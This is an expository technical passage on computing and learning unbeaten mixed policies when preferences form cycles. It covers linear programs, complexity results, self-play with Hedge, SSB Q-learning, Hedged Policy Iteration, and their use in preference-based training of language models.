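Earlier sections gave results for a simple model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the question and the lifelines used. A more realistic model also tracks how many of the four answers the contestant thinks might be right. It has 136 states, or 496 once the state includes the money won so far.

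Under the rule that whoever wins more money is preferred, the double oracle method found an optimal mixture in 8 rounds and 9.0 seconds. Maximising expected winnings took 7.6 seconds and needed only one round, because when the margin is the difference in winnings, the same policy is a best response to every opponent and there is no cycle of policies that each beat the next.

The optimal mixture won more money than the policy with the highest expected winnings in 48% of comparisons and less in 30%. Its margin was 0.48 − 0.30 = 0.18, close to the 0.19 in the simple model.

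Gilbert also tried the method on a model of cancer clinical trials and on small grid worlds, in which an agent moves between squares. Adding the running total to the cancer model raised the number of states only from 5,078 to 5,129, and the method took about two minutes. The grid worlds started with 100 to 400 states but grew to thousands or tens of thousands, and the method took between a few seconds and half an hour. The number of states before adding the total therefore does not predict the running time well.

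### A linear program for long-run behaviour

Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid the list of policies altogether when the rater compares state-action pairs weighted by their long-run frequency. Their linear program chooses an occupancy measure x, which has one entry x(s, a) for each state-action pair. It must satisfy three conditions:

- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair
- the entries add up to 1
- Σₐ x(s', a) = Σ P(s' | s, a)x(s, a) for every state s', where the sum on the right runs over all pairs (s, a)

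The third condition means that the share of time the agent spends in each state equals the rate at which it arrives there.

If the process is unichain, as the earlier theorem on stationary policies also required, the three conditions describe exactly the occupancy measures that the agent can produce. Otherwise, they may also allow measures that the agent can't produce. For example, if there are two rooms with no door between them and the agent starts in room 1, an occupancy measure with all its weight on room 2 can satisfy the conditions even though the agent can never reach that room.

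#### Turning the opponent's problem around

Let y be the opponent's occupancy measure. The player wants an x that maximises the lowest value, over all y, of

Σ x(s, a)M((s, a), (s', a'))y(s', a')

This is not yet a linear program, because it multiplies x by y and combines a maximum with a minimum. But if x is fixed, the opponent's problem is a linear program in y. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program that turns a minimum into a maximum and has the same optimal value. The dual of the opponent's problem is:

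maximise κ, subject to

c(s', a') + Σ P(s'' | s', a')h(s'') − h(s') ≥ κ for every pair (s', a')

where the sum runs over all next states s''. Here c(s', a') = Σ x(s, a)M((s, a), (s', a')) is the player's expected margin at a moment when the opponent takes action a' in state s'. The new variables are κ and one number h(s) for each state. The h terms account for the future, since an opponent may accept a bad moment now to reach a state where it can do better.

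Multiplying each constraint by y(s', a') and adding them up shows why κ is a guarantee. The right side becomes κ, because the entries of y sum to 1. The h terms on the left cancel, because the opponent arrives in each state as often as it is there. This leaves the player's margin against y on the left, so the margin is at least κ for every opponent. By the duality theorem, the largest possible κ equals the player's lowest margin.

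Both the player and the dual now maximise, so the two problems can be combined:

maximise κ over x, h and κ, subject to the dual's constraints and the three conditions on x

This is a linear program because c is linear in x. Its size is easy to count:

| Variables | Number | Constraints | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | \|S\|\|A\| | The dual's constraints | \|S\|\|A\| |
| h | \|S\| | No negative entry in x | \|S\|\|A\| |
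| κ | 1 | Arrivals equal time spent | \|S\| |
| | | Entries of x add up to 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **\|S\|\|A\| + \|S\| + 1** | **Total** | **2\|S\|\|A\| + \|S\| + 1** |

For 20 states and 4 actions, the program has 101 variables and 181 constraints, whereas the table would have a trillion rows. Once x is known, dividing each x(s, a) by the total for its state gives an optimal stationary policy, as explained in the previous section. With only one state, the h terms cancel and the program reduces to the one for a small table, with actions in place of policies.

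The program can be solved in time polynomial in |S||A|. An ordinary reward problem of this kind can also be solved in polynomial time with a linear program, which has 80 variables and 101 constraints in the same example. Colaço Carr and colleagues find the similarity surprising, because pairwise margins can express everything that rewards can and more. However, the input is larger, because the designer must supply a margin for every two state-action pairs, which means 6,400 entries here and 10¹² for a task with a million such pairs. Colaço Carr and colleagues recommend approximate methods for large environments.

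Colaço Carr and colleagues also write that nobody had yet published complexity results for reinforcement learning with pairwise preferences. But in 2017 Gilbert gave a linear program for planning with a fixed number of steps. Its variables are the probability of reaching each combination of state and running total at each time step, and the best margin the opponent can still expect from there. It runs in pseudo-polynomial time, meaning that the time is polynomial in the size of the rewards, not in the number of digits needed to write them. The program by Colaço Carr and colleagues has no running totals and also covers tasks that never end.

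### Why a deterministic plan can be harder to find

A designer who dislikes randomising might prefer the deterministic policy with the lowest exploitability. Finding it can be much harder than finding an optimal mixture. *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility* (Gilbert and Spanjaard, 2017) proves this for decision trees, which represent each possible sequence of choices and chance events as a separate branch.

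If the agent may randomise, a linear program solves the problem in time polynomial in the size of the tree. The program has two variables for each node, the probability that the agent reaches it and the best margin the opponent can get from there on, and it minimises the opponent's margin at the root. If the plan must be deterministic, each action has probability 0 or 1 and the problem becomes NP-hard. It then has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

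The proof turns the logic puzzle 3-SAT into a decision tree. The puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values for the variables makes every clause true.

At the root of the tree, the agent can enter the puzzle or pick one of m "challenges", one for each clause. If it enters, chance selects a variable, each with probability 1/n, and the agent makes it true or false. Chance then selects each clause that this choice satisfies with probability 1/m, and otherwise a blank outcome. The margins, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, are:

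- a clause beats its own challenge by 1
- every challenge beats all other clauses and the blank outcome by 1/(nm)
- all other pairs tie

If a deterministic plan enters the puzzle and satisfies every clause, it reaches each clause with probability at least 1/(nm). Its margin against each challenge is then at least 1/(nm) − (1 − 1/(nm))/(nm) = 1/(nm)² > 0, so the plan is unbeaten. If it leaves some clause unsatisfied, it loses to that clause's challenge. A plan that picks a challenge at the root loses to one that enters and satisfies the matching clause. An unbeaten deterministic plan therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so finding the best deterministic plan would show whether the puzzle has one.

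Randomising makes this tree easy. The agent can enter the puzzle and toss a fair coin for each variable. If every clause contains three different variables, the agent reaches each clause with probability 3/(2nm), which is enough to beat every challenge. It ties with every other policy that enters the puzzle, so it is unbeaten. The agent doesn't have to solve the puzzle, because it no longer needs a single assignment that satisfies all the clauses.

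These margins are circular even between outcomes that involve no chance, which might seem unnatural. Gilbert and Spanjaard therefore replace the outcomes with lotteries over numbers and show that the problem is still NP-hard when the rater prefers the larger number.

#### An easier special case

An optimal deterministic policy is easy to find if the margin between outcomes x and y is proportional to u(x)w(y) − u(y)w(x), for some functions u and w with w always positive. Averaging over outcomes shows that one policy beats another exactly when its ratio E[u]/E[w] is higher. This ratio ranks all policies, so there are no preference cycles and some deterministic policy is optimal.

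To find it, Gilbert and Spanjaard start with any plan and calculate its ratio λ. They then use backward induction to find a plan that maximises the expected value of u − λw, and repeat with the new plan's ratio until the ratio stops rising. For trees with 349,525 decision nodes and 2¹⁰²³ deterministic plans, this took fewer than four passes on average and less than a second.

### Choosing a method

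Polynomial time does not guarantee that a method is practical. The simple quiz model has 33 states, including the money won so far, but about 70,000 nodes when written as a tree. Gilbert compared three exact methods on random trees in which the larger number wins:

| Height of tree | Full linear program | Double oracle | Growing tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.115 s | 0.004 s | 0.004 s |
| 10 | 2.24 s | 0.020 s | 0.012 s |
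| 12 | 53.7 s | 0.160 s | 0.059 s |
| 14 | not run | 1.74 s | 0.26 s |
| 16 | not run | 23.1 s | 2.0 s |

The growing tree combines the other two methods. It starts with only the nodes that one plan can reach and solves the full linear program on them. It then finds a best response in the whole tree and adds the nodes that this response can reach. Every round except the last adds at least one node, so there are at most as many rounds as nodes, and the total time is polynomial. In the smaller tree, the agent can also combine the beginning of one plan with the end of another, whereas the double oracle method can only mix complete plans already in its pool.

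The choice of method therefore depends on the form of the problem:

| Problem | Method |
|---|---|
| Few enough policies to list | Linear program over the mixture weights |
| Decision tree | Linear program over nodes if the tree is small, growing tree if it is large |
| Fixed number of steps, too many policies to list | Double oracle |
| Long-run frequencies in a unichain process | Linear program over occupancy measures |
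| Too many states for exact planning | Approximate methods |

If the rater compares whole trajectories, the double oracle method still works, but the state must record everything the rater uses, which can make exact planning impossible.

### Checking the answer

One best-response calculation is enough to check the mixture, whatever method produced it. The mixture's exploitability is the highest expected reward that any policy can get against it. For long-run frequencies, the designer maximises the average reward per step, where the reward for each state-action pair is its expected margin against the mixture's occupancy measure.

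The check also measures the effect of rounding. If a designer rounds the dice weights to 0.23, 0.23 and 0.54, the best response is B, with a margin of (6 × 0.54 − 14 × 0.23)/36, or about 0.0006. If ties count as half a win, B would win about 50.03% of comparisons, so the error is negligible. The double oracle method can use the same calculation to stop early, for example once no policy can gain more than 0.01.

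The check is conclusive only if the best response is exact. In large simulated robot tasks, Colaço Carr and colleagues could only estimate exploitability, which they did by training another agent to beat the policy. This opponent may miss a winning strategy, so its margin is only a lower bound on the true exploitability. They therefore also plotted the robots' behaviour. In one task, the optimal policy should spend a third of its time on each of three kinds of movement, and the robots moved closer to this split as the estimated exploitability fell.

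## Learning the mixture from comparisons

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities or the rater's margins can't calculate an optimal mixture, but it can learn one by repeated play. It acts, compares the result with its own behaviour, and adjusts its policy. The average of its policies approaches a von Neumann winner, even though the latest policy may never converge.

### Fictitious play

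The oldest method of this kind is fictitious play, which George Brown published in 1951. In each episode, the agent plays a best response to the mixture of all the policies it has played so far. Because the game is symmetric, the agent can use its own past policies in place of an opponent's.

Suppose an agent knows the margins between the dice and starts by throwing B. After it has thrown A, B and C a, b and c times, the total margins of each die against the record, in units of 1/36, are

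- A: 14b − 6c
- B: 6c − 14a
- C: 6a − 6b

The agent throws the die with the highest total next. Dividing this total by the number of episodes gives the exploitability of the agent's average policy. The first 61 episodes go as follows:

| Episodes | Die thrown | Share of A, B and C so far | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.389 |
| 2–5 | A | 80%, 20%, 0% | 0.100 |
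| 6–18 | C | 22%, 6%, 72% | 0.034 |
| 19–25 | B | 16%, 32%, 52% | 0.038 |
| 26–35 | A | 40%, 23%, 37% | 0.029 |
| 36–61 | C | 23%, 13%, 64% | 0.017 |

While the agent keeps throwing the same die, that die's total does not change, because the die ties with itself. The exploitability therefore falls because the number of episodes grows. Exploitability can rise a little when another die takes the lead, as it does at episode 18, from 0.029 to 0.034.

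Gilbert and colleagues use the same property to prove convergence. They consider a smooth version in which the average policy p moves continuously towards a best response b. The exploitability L = M(b, p) then changes at the rate

M(b, b − p) = M(b, b) − M(b, p) = −L

so it shrinks exponentially. The version with separate episodes follows this path more and more closely, because each new episode changes the average by less than the one before.

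In a real task, the agent sees only one outcome per episode rather than the full distribution. It can record how often each outcome has occurred, which for the dice takes only six numbers. This record is unreliable at first. If B shows 3 and then A shows 4 and 1, die A seems to have a margin of 4/9 against the record, but its true margin against a mixture of one-third B and two-thirds A is 7/54. Gilbert and colleagues prove that these errors average out and that the exploitability still tends to zero.

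### SSB Q-learning

Finding a best response is an ordinary reward problem, but solving it by planning requires the transition probabilities. Gilbert and colleagues avoid this requirement with SSB Q-learning, named after skew-symmetric bilinear utilities. The agent must know the margins between final outcomes but can learn everything else by acting.

The algorithm keeps two sets of numbers. The first is an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state. After taking action a in state s and reaching state s', the agent updates it:

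Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + max Q(s', b) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions b available in s'. The reward r is zero until the episode ends, when it is the expected margin of the final outcome against the record. The second set is the record. At the end of an episode, the agent moves the frequency of the outcome that occurred a fraction β of the way towards 1, and all other frequencies the same fraction of the way towards 0.

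Ordinary Q-learning assumes fixed rewards, but here the rewards change with the record. Gilbert and colleagues therefore update the action values much faster than the record. In their experiments, the step size for the record, β, is 1/(k + 1) after k recorded episodes, and the step size for the action values, α, is 1/(n + 1)^0.55 after n visits to a state-action pair. After 1,000 updates of each, α is about 0.022 and β about 0.001. After a million, α is about 500 times as large as β. The action values thus have time to approach a best response before the record changes much.

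The agent also has to keep trying every action, so it acts completely at random in a tenth of episodes, which it leaves out of the record. Gilbert and colleagues prove that the record's exploitability tends to zero with probability 1. The agent's actual behaviour includes the random episodes, so its exploitability can stay above zero, but it ends up no higher than 0.1.

For the dice, exploitability should end up far lower. A random episode produces A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, so the overall frequencies should approach about 26%, 23% and 51%. This mixture has an exploitability of 0.006. In a run of 10 million steps, the frequencies traced smaller and smaller triangles around this point. The die with the highest estimated value kept changing, while that value approached zero.

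#### The race against the clock

The race mentioned at the start of the report is a harder test. The track has six positions, and the car can go at three speeds. At each step the driver speeds up, slows down or stays at the same speed, and the risk of leaving the track depends on this choice, the current speed and the difficulty of that part of the track. Gilbert and colleagues compared SSB Q-learning with ordinary Q-learning under three hand-set rewards. Each reward subtracted the finishing time, and the three differed only in the penalty for dropping out. The last three columns give SSB Q-learning's results against each reward-based driver, averaged over 20 runs:

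| Driver | Drops out | Average finishing time | SSB wins | SSB wins or ties | SSB's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB Q-learning | 41% | 5.29 | – | – | – |
| Penalty 10 | 48% | 4.34 | 37% | 64% | 0.01 |
| Penalty 25 | 31% | 7.14 | 48% | 66% | 0.14 |
| Penalty 40 | 26% | 9.09 | 54% | 66% | 0.20 |

Each margin can be calculated from the two columns before it. Against the driver with penalty 40, for example, SSB Q-learning wins 54% of races and loses 34%, so its margin is 0.54 − 0.34 = 0.20.

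SSB Q-learning clearly outperforms the two more cautious drivers but practically ties with the driver whose penalty is 10, so a well-chosen reward can do about as well in this task. With SSB Q-learning, however, the designer doesn't have to find the right penalty by trial and error. The result also shows that the designer's preferences favor trying to win races even with a 41% chance of dropping out.

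### Why self-play works

Fictitious play is one of many methods in which an agent learns by playing against itself. Regret theory provides a general guarantee for such methods, where regret is how much better the agent would have done with the best fixed policy in hindsight.

Let p₁, …, p_T be the mixed policies that the agent uses in T rounds, and let p̄ be their average. If the opponent in each round is the agent's own current policy, the regret is

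R_T = max_π Σ M(π, p_t) − Σ M(p_t, p_t)

where both sums run over all rounds. The second sum is zero, because every policy ties with itself. By linearity, the first sum equals T times M(π, p̄). Dividing by T gives

R_T / T = max_π M(π, p̄)

The right side is the exploitability of the average policy p̄, so the average regret equals this exploitability. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that its average regret tends to zero, whatever payoffs it faces. When such an algorithm plays against itself, the exploitability of its average policy therefore tends to zero.

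Swamy and colleagues state this result with an extra factor of 2 because they add up what each of the two players could gain by switching policies. By symmetry, this sum is twice the exploitability.

#### A no-regret algorithm

One no-regret algorithm is Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed in the 1990s. It starts with equal weights on n policies and, after each round, multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how well the policy would have done:

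p_{t+1}(i) ∝ p_t(i) exp(η M(πᵢ, p_t))

The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and η is the learning rate.

In self-play, the bound on the regret has a short proof. Let G_t(i) be the total margin of πᵢ over the first t rounds, and let Φ_t be the sum of exp(ηG_t(i)) over all policies. At the start, Φ₀ = n. In each round, this sum grows by the factor

Φ_t / Φ_{t−1} = Σ p_t(i) exp(η M(πᵢ, p_t))

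For any x between −1 and 1, eˣ is at most 1 + x + x². If η is at most 1, the factor is therefore at most 1 + ηM(p_t, p_t) + η². The middle term is zero, again because a policy ties with itself. This leaves 1 + η², which is at most exp(η²), so Φ_T is at most n exp(η²T).

The sum Φ_T is also at least as large as each of its terms, exp(ηG_T(i)). Taking logarithms gives

G_T(i) ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT for every policy πᵢ

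With η = √(ln n / T), the right side is 2√(T ln n). Dividing by T shows that the exploitability of the average policy is at most 2√(ln n / T) if T ≥ ln n.

For the three dice, this guarantees an exploitability of 0.01 after about 44,000 rounds. For a trillion policies, it takes about 1.1 million rounds, only 25 times as many. But each round would update a trillion weights, so larger tasks need a more compact method.

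#### A second proof of existence

This argument does not use the minimax theorem, so it also gives a new proof that an optimal mixture exists. If we run Hedge for longer and longer periods and record the average policy each time, the exploitability of these averages tends to zero. The set of mixtures of finitely many policies is compact, so some subsequence of the averages converges to a mixture w. Exploitability is a continuous function of the weights, so w has zero exploitability and is a von Neumann winner.

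### One learner or two

Earlier methods trained two learners against each other. Dudík and colleagues do this for one-step problems and call it sparring. In each round, both learners see the same context and choose an action, and each receives the result of comparing the two actions from its own side. With K actions and N policies, the first learner's average policy has an exploitability of order √(K ln N / m) after m comparisons, with high probability. The method must store a weight for every policy.

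Dudík and colleagues also give two algorithms whose time and memory grow only with the logarithm of the number of policies. The agent first compares randomly chosen pairs of actions, then solves the game on the recorded data, using an ordinary classification algorithm to search for good policies. Reaching exploitability ε takes on the order of K² ln N / ε² comparisons, which is worse by a factor of K. The classification algorithm must also reliably find the best policy for given losses.

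Wang and colleagues extend the two-learner approach to tasks with several steps in which the rater compares final states. Each learner acts in its own copy of the environment, and after both episodes end, the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser 0. Each learner therefore faces fixed transition probabilities but a reward that changes as its opponent learns. This is an adversarial Markov decision process, for which no-regret algorithms already existed. If the states and actions are few enough to list, the learners need on the order of |S|²|A|H³/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps. For a class of larger problems with linear structure, the guarantee is much weaker, with the number of episodes growing as 1/ε⁷.

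Wang and colleagues left open whether the problem could be reduced to ordinary reinforcement learning with a single learner. A year later, Swamy and colleagues showed that a single learner is enough, although its reward keeps changing. Suppose two copies of the same algorithm play each other, starting with the same policy and sharing any random numbers they use. By skew-symmetry, they face the same payoffs, so they make the same updates and have the same policy in every round. The second copy is therefore redundant.

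For tasks with several steps, the theoretical version of this method runs Hedge separately at every history. After T rounds, its average policy has exploitability at most 4H√(ln|A| / T). This bound does not depend on the number of histories because the updates happen in parallel, but the agent must store action probabilities for every history.

The guarantees of the different methods are:

| Method | Learners | Rater compares | Order of the amount needed for exploitability ε |
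|---|---|---|---|
| Sparring | 2 | Actions in one step | K ln N / ε² comparisons |
| Adversarial decision process | 2 | Final states | \|S\|²\|A\|H³/ε² episodes |
| Self-play | 1 | Whole trajectories | H² ln\|A\| / ε² rounds |

The last row counts rounds of self-play, unlike the other rows, so it may not be the best even though it looks that way. Each round assumes that the agent knows the exact expected margins against its current policy, which could take many episodes and comparisons to estimate.

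Swamy and colleagues also analyse a version with finitely many policies and one comparison per round. The agent draws two policies from its current mixture, compares them, and credits the result to the first. It divides the result by the probability of drawing that policy, because rarely drawn policies get less feedback. This makes the estimates correct on average, and the exploitability still falls like 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

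Searching for a mixture can still be fast when a single policy is best. Suppose one policy beats every other by more than Δ, and no margin between the others exceeds Δ. Swamy and colleagues prove that the exploitability then falls like N/(ΔT), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is much faster than 1/√T when T is large.

### Self-play against reward modelling

In the practical version of self-play by Swamy and colleagues, the agent keeps a queue of its recent trajectories. The reward for a new trajectory is its average margin against those in the queue, divided equally among its steps. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then use these rewards. In the experiments, the queue held between 10 and 1,000 trajectories.

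The baseline was reward modelling, which kept updating its fitted reward function with new comparisons during training. The two methods otherwise used the same learning algorithms and network sizes.

One experiment had three options and three groups of raters. Each group cared about only one pair of options, and together the groups' preferences formed a cycle. Swamy and colleagues could calculate the exact optimal mixture for each set of group sizes. The average choices under self-play over 50 million steps matched this mixture almost exactly, while reward modelling usually settled on a single option.

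In principle, reward modelling could also follow the cycle if it updated the reward function often enough. The reward would then approximate the margin against the current policy, which is what self-play uses. But when Swamy and colleagues tried more frequent updates, learning became unstable.

Another experiment used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that walks on a flat surface. The rater judged each trajectory by where the robot ended up, giving 70% of the weight to direction and 30% to distance. On direction, a trajectory lost to any other that ended up to 45 degrees ahead of it around the centre. On distance, the rater preferred trajectories that ended farther from the centre, up to a distance of 10. No direction is best, because another direction always lies slightly ahead. By symmetry, an optimal mixture should cover all directions evenly.

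During training, the robot's final position moved in full circles with a radius of about 10, so on average it covered all directions. This result is less conclusive than the one with three options, because Swamy and colleagues could not calculate the optimal mixture for Ant and did not report how reward modelling did on the same task.

The experiments also included tasks with a true reward, where reward modelling should have an advantage. When the rater always preferred the trajectory with the higher reward, self-play with 1 million comparisons did as well as or better than reward modelling with 2.5 million. But when some answers were randomly reversed, self-play did noticeably worse on some tasks, because it uses each answer directly, while a fitted reward function averages out such errors. Self-play is therefore most useful when preferences really form cycles, and less useful when apparent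 cycles are due to noise.

### Hedged Policy Iteration

When the rater compares state-action pairs by their long-run frequency, the agent doesn't need a separate set of action probabilities for every history. Hedged Policy Iteration, by Colaço Carr and colleagues, runs Hedge once for each state. Each round has three steps:

1. Calculate the occupancy measure of the current policy, and add it to a running average.
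2. Calculate Q(s, a), the total expected margin against the current policy when the agent starts in state s, takes action a and then follows the current policy.
3. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(ηQ(s, a)), and rescale the probabilities in each state so that they add up to 1.

After the last round, the algorithm returns the stationary policy whose occupancy measure equals the running average.

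The total in step 2 stays finite even though the task never ends. The current policy ties with itself in the long run, so only the early steps contribute much. This requires the process to be unichain and aperiodic, where aperiodic means that no policy makes the agent cycle through the states with a fixed period.

It may seem surprising that separate updates in each state lead to a policy that is good overall. The reason is an identity. Let V(s) be the average of Q(s, a) under the current policy's action probabilities. The margin of any policy π over the current policy π' is then

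M(π, π') = Σ x(s, a)[Q(s, a) − V(s)]

where x is the occupancy measure of π. Hedge ensures that, in every state, no fixed action has an average advantage Q(s, a) − V(s) much above zero over all rounds. An average of these advantages weighted by x can't be much above zero either, so no policy has a large margin over the average.

After K rounds with a suitable learning rate, the exploitability is at most

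4τ√(ln|A| / K)

for margins between −1 and 1. The constant τ reflects how long policies take to settle into their long-run behaviour. The number of states does not appear directly, but τ may be larger when there are more states.

#### Results in 13 tasks

For large tasks, Colaço Carr and colleagues replaced the exact calculations with neural networks and sampled experience. They tested a variant called HPI-Clip, which limits how much each update can change the action probabilities. They compared both with the practical self-play method of Swamy and colleagues on 13 simulated robot tasks with up to 2,048 steps per episode.

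In 11 standard tasks, the margin was the difference between the rewards. The other two had cyclic preferences. Learning efficiency was the area under the learning curve, which is larger when performance rises sooner. The table counts the tasks in which a method was clearly better or worse than self-play, meaning that the 95% confidence intervals from ten runs did not overlap:

| Tasks | Hedged Policy Iteration | HPI-Clip |
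|---|---|---|
| 11 with rewards | 6 better, 1 worse | 7 better, 1 worse |
| 2 with cycles | 2 better | 2 better |
| 11 with rewards, learned margins | 8 better, 1 worse | 7 better, 1 worse |
| 2 with cycles, learned margins | 2 better | 2 better |

In the last two rows, the agent did not have the true margins, so it used a group of three models trained on 100,000 comparisons between recorded trajectories.

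These results are better evidence about efficient learning than about mixing. In the 11 tasks with rewards, some deterministic policy is optimal, so only two tasks test whether the agent can handle a cycle. Hedged Policy Iteration also gets more detailed feedback, with a margin for every step, while self-play spreads one result over the whole episode. As Colaço Carr and colleagues averaged the feedback over more steps, performance fell in most tasks, so much of the advantage seems to come from knowing which steps were good. A designer whose raters can only judge whole episodes would not have this information.

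### The latest policy and the average

The guarantees for self-play and Hedged Policy Iteration apply to the average policy. The latest policy can keep cycling, and with Hedge it can even move away from the optimum. For the dice, this follows from a short calculation. Let w be the optimal mixture, and measure the distance from the current policy to w by the KL divergence

D_t = Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ / p_t(i))

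One update with Hedge changes it by

D_{t+1} − D_t = ln Z_t − ηM(w, p_t), where Z_t = Σ p_t(i) exp(η M(πᵢ, p_t))

The term M(w, p_t) is zero because the optimal mixture ties with every die. An average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, so Z_t is at least exp(ηM(p_t, p_t)), which is 1. The distance therefore never falls, and it rises in every round unless the agent starts at the optimum. For example, starting from equal weights with η = 1, the first update raises the weight of A from 33% to 36%, further from its optimal weight of 23%.

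A designer can easily miss this problem because an agent's expected margin against itself is always zero, so its training reward looks the same whether it is improving, cycling or moving away from the optimum. A better test is to compare the latest policy with ones saved earlier in training. If it beats recent versions but loses to older ones, it is probably cycling.

Swamy and colleagues mention variants of Hedge whose latest policy does converge, though more slowly if the agent sees only one comparison per round. Regularised training, which the next section covers, is another solution.

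#### Returning a single policy

The practical version by Swamy and colleagues returns whichever policy from training does best on validation data. This is reasonable if there is a Condorcet winner, but it can discard the learned mixture if there is a cycle. In SSB Q-learning on the dice, the policy with the highest estimated values always throws the same die. Even the best die has an exploitability of 1/6, while the record's exploitability approaches zero. In the Ant task, a saved policy that always ends in roughly the same direction would lose to one that ends slightly ahead of it.

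One way to keep the mixture is to save policies at regular intervals and draw one at the start of each episode. The intervals must be short enough that the saved policies cover every part of the cycle.

Hedged Policy Iteration can instead train one policy to imitate experience collected throughout training. In the version with neural networks, the designer chooses the number of imitation steps. With the default of zero, the algorithm returns the latest policy and the guarantee no longer applies.

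### Checking a learned mixture

In a large task, a designer can only estimate a learned mixture's exploitability, and a weak search for opponents makes the mixture look better than it is. For example, the mixture of A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3 has an exploitability of 7/54, but a search that finds only C would give an estimate of 1/18, less than half the true value.

In their two cyclic tasks, Colaço Carr and colleagues repeated this search after every 200,000 steps of training, each time against 100 trajectories sampled from the policy they were testing. They had to train a new opponent for each search, which was one reason they chose tasks that were relatively fast to simulate. They also replaced Ant with a simulated arm because estimates of exploitability were more reliable for the arm.

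A designer can make the search stronger by training several opponents from different starting points and by including saved policies from earlier in training.

Noise can cause the opposite error. If a designer tests many opponents and reports the highest measured margin, that margin may just be high by chance. Fresh comparisons for the chosen opponent remove this bias. With n comparisons, the standard error of a margin is at most 1/√n, so it takes about 40,000 comparisons to put a margin of 0.01 two standard errors from zero.

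### Errors in the estimated margins

This check assumes that the margins are correct, but they often come from a limited number of comparisons or from a model of the rater. Small errors in the margins cause only limited harm.

Let M̂ be a skew-symmetric table of estimates in which no entry differs from the true margin by more than ε, and let w be a von Neumann winner for M̂. For any policy π,

M(w, π) = M̂(w, π) + [M(w, π) − M̂(w, π)] ≥ 0 − ε

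The first term is not negative because w is unbeaten according to the estimates. The second is a weighted average of errors, each at least −ε. The true exploitability of w is therefore at most ε. If the agent has found only an approximate w, with estimated exploitability δ, the true exploitability is at most ε + δ.

For example, suppose the estimates are that A beats B by 0.3, B beats C by 0.2, and C beats A by 0.2. The first estimate is too low by 0.089, and the others are too high by 0.033. The estimated optimum gives A, B and C weights of 29%, 29% and 43%, compared with the correct 23%, 23% and 54%. Its exploitability is 0.04, less than half the largest error.

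The weights can be much less accurate. If all the true margins are close to zero, small errors can change their signs and turn an even mixture into a single policy. By the same bound, this policy is still almost unbeaten, but a designer cannot rely much on the exact weights.

Dudík and colleagues prove a weaker bound, in which errors of ε can cost 2ε. Their table of estimates need not be skew-symmetric, so even its best mixture may have a worst estimated margin of −ε, and the estimation error can cost another ε. A designer can avoid the extra cost by replacing each estimate M̂(π, π') with

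[M̂(π, π') − M̂(π', π)]/2

The new table is skew-symmetric, and its largest error is no greater than before.

The bound requires the estimates to be accurate for every policy that could beat the mixture, including policies that behave unlike anything in the data. This is hard to achieve with a learned model of the rater, which may be accurate for typical trajectories but badly wrong for unusual ones. Training can also steer the agent towards trajectories that the model overrates. Repeating the check with the same model would not reveal these errors, so the final comparisons should come from the raters themselves.

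## Applying the method to language models

The theory also applies to language models. The prompt is the context, the response is the trajectory, and a policy is a rule for choosing a response to each prompt. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and the margin between two models is an average over prompts. If responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so an unbeaten mixture exists, but there are far too many responses to list. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). This allows more than 10⁵¹⁰ different responses of 100 tokens.

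### Sampling as randomisation

A language model normally draws each token at random, so it already defines a distribution over responses. It can reproduce any mixture of responses because the probabilities for each token depend on the prompt and all earlier tokens.

In the earlier example, three groups of raters had shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, and the optimal mixture was A with 50%, B with 20% and C with 30%. If A is "Yes, always", B is "Yes, sometimes" and C is "No", the model should begin with "Yes" 70% of the time, and then continue with "always" with probability 5/7 or "sometimes" with probability 2/7. This gives A a probability of 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5. In general, to find a token's probability, we take the responses in the mixture that match the text so far and compute the share of their total probability that belongs to those continuing with that token.

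Developers sometimes use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. The model in the example would then always answer "Yes, always", which loses to "No" by 0.2, instead of using the unbeaten mixture that training produced. Greedy decoding may also miss the most likely response. If the probabilities of A, B and C were 35%, 25% and 40%, the model would still begin with "Yes" and end up with A, even though C is the most likely response.

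Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the draws are, has a milder version of the same effect. A temperature of 0.5 squares the token probabilities and rescales them. In the original example, this raises A's probability from 50% to 73% and the exploitability from zero to 0.09.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) turns the search for an unbeaten policy into a training method for language models. It replaces the usual reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a rater prefers the first. The preference model starts as a language model that can already answer "which is better, 1 or 2?" and is trained further on human comparisons.

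A preference model can represent cycles, which a reward model can't, and it may also be more accurate. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds, both trained from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same data. On a public test, the preference model chose the better response for 94.8% of reasoning questions, compared with 87.8% for the reward model. The two were about equally accurate on ordinary chat.

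Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium is less sensitive to who the raters are. In their example, each of three groups cares about only one pair of responses: the first prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B. If the first group is slightly smaller than the other two, a fitted reward is highest for A, and a model that fully maximises it always answers A. If the first group is slightly larger, the model always answers B. The equilibrium mixture instead changes gradually with the group sizes. With groups of 30%, 35% and 35%, it answers A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%.

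#### The game with a penalty

The method does not look for an unbeaten mixture directly. It uses the game described earlier, in which each player also pays a penalty for drifting away from a reference model μ:

M_τ(π, π') = M(π, π') − τ KL(π‖μ) + τ KL(π'‖μ)

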